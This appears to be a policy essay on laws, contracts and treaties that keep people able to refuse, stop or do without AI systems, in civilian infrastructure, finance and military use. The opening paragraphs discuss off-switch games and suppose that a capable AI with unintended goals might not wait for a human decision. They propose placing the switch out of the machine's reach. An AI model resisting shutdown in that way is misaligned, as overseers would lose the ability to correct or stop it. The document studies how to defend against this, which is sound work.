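Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer to a rational person without loss if she knows everything it knows or it can tell her everything it has observed. An opaque system that combines thousands of sensor readings may be unable to report them in a form she can use. Partial explanations may not solve this, because in some versions of the game, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, makes it best for the machine to defer less often.

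These games involve a single decision and a machine that shares the person's goals. A pump controller does not reason about its off switch, and a more capable system might have learned goals that its designers did not intend. Such a system might have no reason to wait for a person's decision, even if that person's judgment were perfect. Engineers should therefore put the switch where the machine cannot reach it. Sha requires that the simple controller be protected from faults in the complex software, and Nesti and colleagues built their pendulum this way. The neural network had no direct connection to the motor, so all its commands had to pass through a protected part of the computer that could block them.

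## Laws, contracts and treaties that protect the power to refuse

A simple backup controller or a spare crew costs money every year and may never be used, so an organisation will often do without one unless it is required to have it. Laws, contracts and treaties can require organisations to preserve people's ability to refuse AI systems. The main ones differ in whom they bind and in what they help people reject.

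| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it helps people reject | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that make or use high-risk civilian AI | One output, or the running system | National authorities, with fines |
| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | A technology supplier | Financial supervisors |
| NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum | American defence and intelligence agencies | A technology supplier | The agencies and the White House |
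| US Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | A weapon's choice of target, or the weapon itself | Senior officials, who can waive their own review |
| US-China statement of November 2024 | Neither government legally | An AI system's advice to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Still under negotiation | Nobody yet |

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

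Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand what it can do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to ignore or reverse any output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

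The Act is strongest on giving people the authority to reject a bad output, and it also tries to give them a reason to do so. It does less to ensure they have time, because its duties apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Making reviewers aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since experiments have found that instructions do not prevent it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that monitors water pressure clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether software that decides which power stations to start does. The formal definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's explanatory text is narrower, describing safety components of infrastructure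 as systems that protect it but that it does not need in order to function. A utility that could not run its grid without an AI scheduler might therefore argue that the scheduler is too essential to count as a safety component. If that argument succeeded, it would exempt the systems on which people depend most.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Systems that reach the market before the duties apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a utility that buys its software in 2027 could run it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

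The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own security. A model that an army uses only to find vehicles in satellite pictures would be exempt, but the Act would apply if a grid operator bought the same model for a safety function.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't protect the ability to stop relying on an AI system. A control room could have a working stop button but nobody able to run the grid once the system is off. The Act mentions backup plans only as one way makers may make a system robust. A separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires energy companies to plan for business continuity and disaster recovery, but not specifically to show that they could work without an AI system.

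### Exit plans for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires financial companies to have an exit plan for each outside technology service that supports an important function. The company would use the plan if the supplier failed, the service deteriorated or the company ended the contract. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the company would move the service and its data to another supplier, or back in-house, without disrupting customers. The company must test the plan and review it periodically, and its contract must oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

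A bank can meet the exit plan requirement in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) by planning to switch from one AI supplier to another. DORA doesn't require an exit plan for a model that the bank's own staff built and run. The law makes it easier to leave a supplier but does not ensure that anyone could do the work without AI.

The duty would suit electricity fairly well, because it would make utilities estimate how long withdrawal takes. If a utility would need 24 months to rebuild its old forecasting methods, but its supplier has to continue the service for only 6, a regulator can ask how the utility would cover the remaining 18. The regulator should also ask for a plan that uses no AI, with separate provisions for the first hour, the first week and the first year, since switching suppliers will not help an operator whose controller has just failed. Small utilities would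 find this expensive, but they could share trained staff, as they already share repair crews after storms.

Armed forces could adopt exit plans too, but a standard of no disruption makes little sense in a war. Each command could instead state the minimum it must still be able to do if it stops using a system, such as producing a certain number of intelligence reports each day. Unlike a bank, which answers to an outside supervisor, a defence ministry mostly checks itself. Its exit plans would have to be secret, because they would show an enemy which essential software to attack. Auditors or legislators with security clearance could still read the plans and watch the tests.

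### Several suppliers, local copies and a funded fallback

The American government has mainly responded to dependence by seeking more suppliers. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders defence and intelligence agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

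The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Most of this protects the government's power to keep using AI and reduces the supplier's power to refuse. There is a good democratic argument for that, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But it leaves officials and soldiers as the main people who can object to a dangerous use. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. Its public text does not require a fallback that works without AI, though the classified annex might. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone outside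 the government could enforce in court.

A choice of suppliers does little for an agency that cannot move its work from one to another. To switch, it needs data in a format other software can read, the legal right to use that data, copies of its own prompts and workflows, and a set of tasks with known answers for testing a replacement. A Pentagon instruction from September 2026 requires contracts to give the department enough intellectual property and data rights to run, maintain and modify its software over the long term, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

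Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to control or oversee it. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and maintain key parts of the technology, especially the data systems that models learn from, without breaking completely with commercial suppliers. They accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives civilian buyers some help in switching suppliers. A cloud customer can leave on two months' notice and normally complete the move within 30 days, and from January 2027 suppliers cannot charge for switching. The Act makes data easier to move, but a prompt written for one model may still fail on another.

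An organisation can also keep a copy of a model on its own computers, where neither the supplier nor an internet failure can shut it off. Engineers can test a version that stays the same, so updates do not invalidate their results. But the copy is as opaque as the original, needs expensive hardware, and may become less accurate as conditions change.

None of these measures protects an organisation that has to stop using AI altogether. Suppose that in any given year each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable, independently of the others, and there is a 1 per cent chance that researchers discover a weakness that makes every model unsafe to use. With one supplier, the organisation has about a 6 per cent chance of losing all its AI. A second supplier cuts this to 1.2 per cent and a third to 1.0 per cent, but adding more suppliers cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

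A fallback without AI would help in that case, but an organisation may have little financial reason to keep one. If a fallback costs a utility 2 million dollars a year and has a 1 per cent chance of being needed each year, it pays for itself only if it prevents a loss of more than 200 million. A blackout might cost society 500 million but the utility only 50 million, because customers bear the rest. The utility would then save money by cutting a fallback that is worth its cost to society.

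Many electricity markets pay power stations to stand ready for demand that rarely comes, and add the cost to customers' bills. Regulators could fund crews who can run systems manually in the same way, provided they pass unannounced drills.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The current text, from January 2023, commits the Department of Defense to designing these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

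A strike can meet this standard without a person approving it. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A commander who decides when and where to release a drone, and what kind of vehicle it may attack, could be exercising appropriate judgment even if the software chooses the particular vehicle.

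The directive also requires that trained operators have controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for deactivating the weapon. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it should stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces can use them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a ship from more missiles than its crew could handle.

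The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a law that requires the defence secretary to give notice of such waivers.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic added that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments and was then a Pentagon policy official, acknowledged that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

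The criticism is fair, but a stricter rule could also fail. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship might be unable to defend itself, or its crew might simply approve everything. A better rule could require commanders to record, before each mission, where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which targets, so that someone could later check whether their judgment was appropriate.

A more serious gap is that the directive covers only weapons. It therefore leaves out targeting software such as Maven, which does not fire anything but strongly influences what people fire at. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. This would extend the reviews to the software armies are most likely to come to depend on. It would also slow updates, which users would dislike.

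NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and review it every year after that. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for clearer definitions because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. By early December there was no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

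Other Pentagon documents suggest that the department wants people to have a smaller role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. The doctrine warns that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The department also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

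The Pentagon has not always followed even its own milder guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors asked officials about 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

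Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but the office that helps staff understand them had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The principles are non-binding guidance from a 2021 memo.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This protects a leader's power to override a machine's advice, but it is only a political promise, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also does not cover the warning systems that leaders rely on to know what is happening, so a president with the authority to refuse a machine's advice might still see no reason to refuse it.

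The promise not to automate launch decisions may last because a country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack gains little military advantage by breaking it. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals could go further and insist that each other's armed forces stay under human control. Each side could want this without trusting the other's generals, as long as it thought a fully autonomous enemy would be more dangerous.

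Later additions have been modest. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could be useful, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that if an opaque system causes an accident that looks like an attack, its owner may be unable to explain what went wrong or promise that it will not happen again.

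### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

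About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The UN General Assembly does not require consensus. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

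The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict others. The ban on unpredictable weapons would stop armies from adopting, and then coming to depend on, weapons they do not understand well enough to control. But negotiators would have to agree on how much testing is enough to show that a weapon is predictable.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but about 160 countries remain in it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they felt threatened by Russia. A treaty without the major powers can therefore change what most armies do, but it may lose the members with the strongest military reasons to leave.

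### Proposals to preserve human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for broader measures than any of these laws. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI may own or decide alone, and taxing the revenue it generates. They also propose requiring AI to produce work that people can understand, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests.

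A country that adopted the tax or the limits on AI could fall behind one that did not. Requiring AI systems to produce work people can understand would directly help people find a reason to refuse, but researchers do not yet know how to meet that requirement for many of the most capable models. AI delegates could help people keep up with complicated decisions, but people would then depend on the delegates.

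Measurement looks like the most practical option, since an organisation can begin without waiting for its rivals. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the open research questions are when AI stops helping people and starts displacing them, when people's influence becomes critically weak, and which remedies work. Nobody can yet be confident that a limit such as "no more than 40 per cent of decisions" is the right one. Repeated drills without AI could at least show whether an organisation's fallback is getting worse.

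Fujimoto and Benz also argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control, because diplomats lack the technical tools to check military AI. They want researchers to define dangerous capabilities, develop ways for rival countries to inspect one another's systems, and study how adversaries can cooperate. They suggest monitoring the computing power that countries use for military AI. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but say researchers still need to test this.

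Monitoring computing power might miss a lot of military AI. Armed forces buy models that companies trained for civilian customers, so much of the computing takes place before a model has any military use. A drone's guidance software can also run on a small chip. Monitoring would be more useful for detecting a large secret project to train a military model.

#### Verification and secrecy

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts developed equipment that told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Research into the internal workings of models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept, and a government that opened its systems to inspection might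 reveal weaknesses an enemy could use.

Countries could partly avoid this problem by checking how people use a weapon instead of what is inside its model. Each command could keep a record of who approved each attack, what they saw and how long they took. Every day it would give the other side a *hash* of that day's record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the original. After a disputed strike, inspectors could ask for that day's record and check it against the hash, while the other records stayed secret. This would make it much harder to invent a human decision afterwards, though it would not prove that the record was complete or honest when the command wrote it.

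Fujimoto and Benz accept that agreement looks very difficult now. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and the ban on biological weapons still has no inspections after decades of talks. They think these obstacles make the risks more urgent. For now, they favour measures that build confidence through openness without requiring anyone to give up weapons.

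Verification is much easier for civilian systems. A regulator can enter a control room, ask the crew to run the grid without AI for an hour and observe the result.

#### Cost and speed

Cost is a reasonable objection to requiring every company to keep a full manual fallback. A small factory that can stop production for a week without hurting anyone does not need one. The requirement makes more sense for functions whose loss would endanger people who had no say in the decision to automate, such as a water company's customers.

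For armed forces, the greater drawback may be lost speed. If an army has to wait for human approval and its enemy does not, the army may lose soldiers or territory, and its government may abandon the rule. But delay is more dangerous in some tasks than in others. A ship has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas a planner choosing buildings to bomb next week can usually spend another hour checking them. Directive 3000.09 already makes a similar distinction by exempting some defensive systems from review. A treaty could likewise allow fast automatic defence within a small area but require a human decision before attacks on people or on targets far away.

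A treaty requiring a live human decision for every strike would be hard to apply to Ukraine's long-range drones, because the decision would require a radio link that Russian jamming may cut. Ukraine would probably have to choose between obeying the treaty and stopping Russian supply trucks. Ukraine could instead restrict the drones to attacking military vehicles on roads where it expects no civilians.
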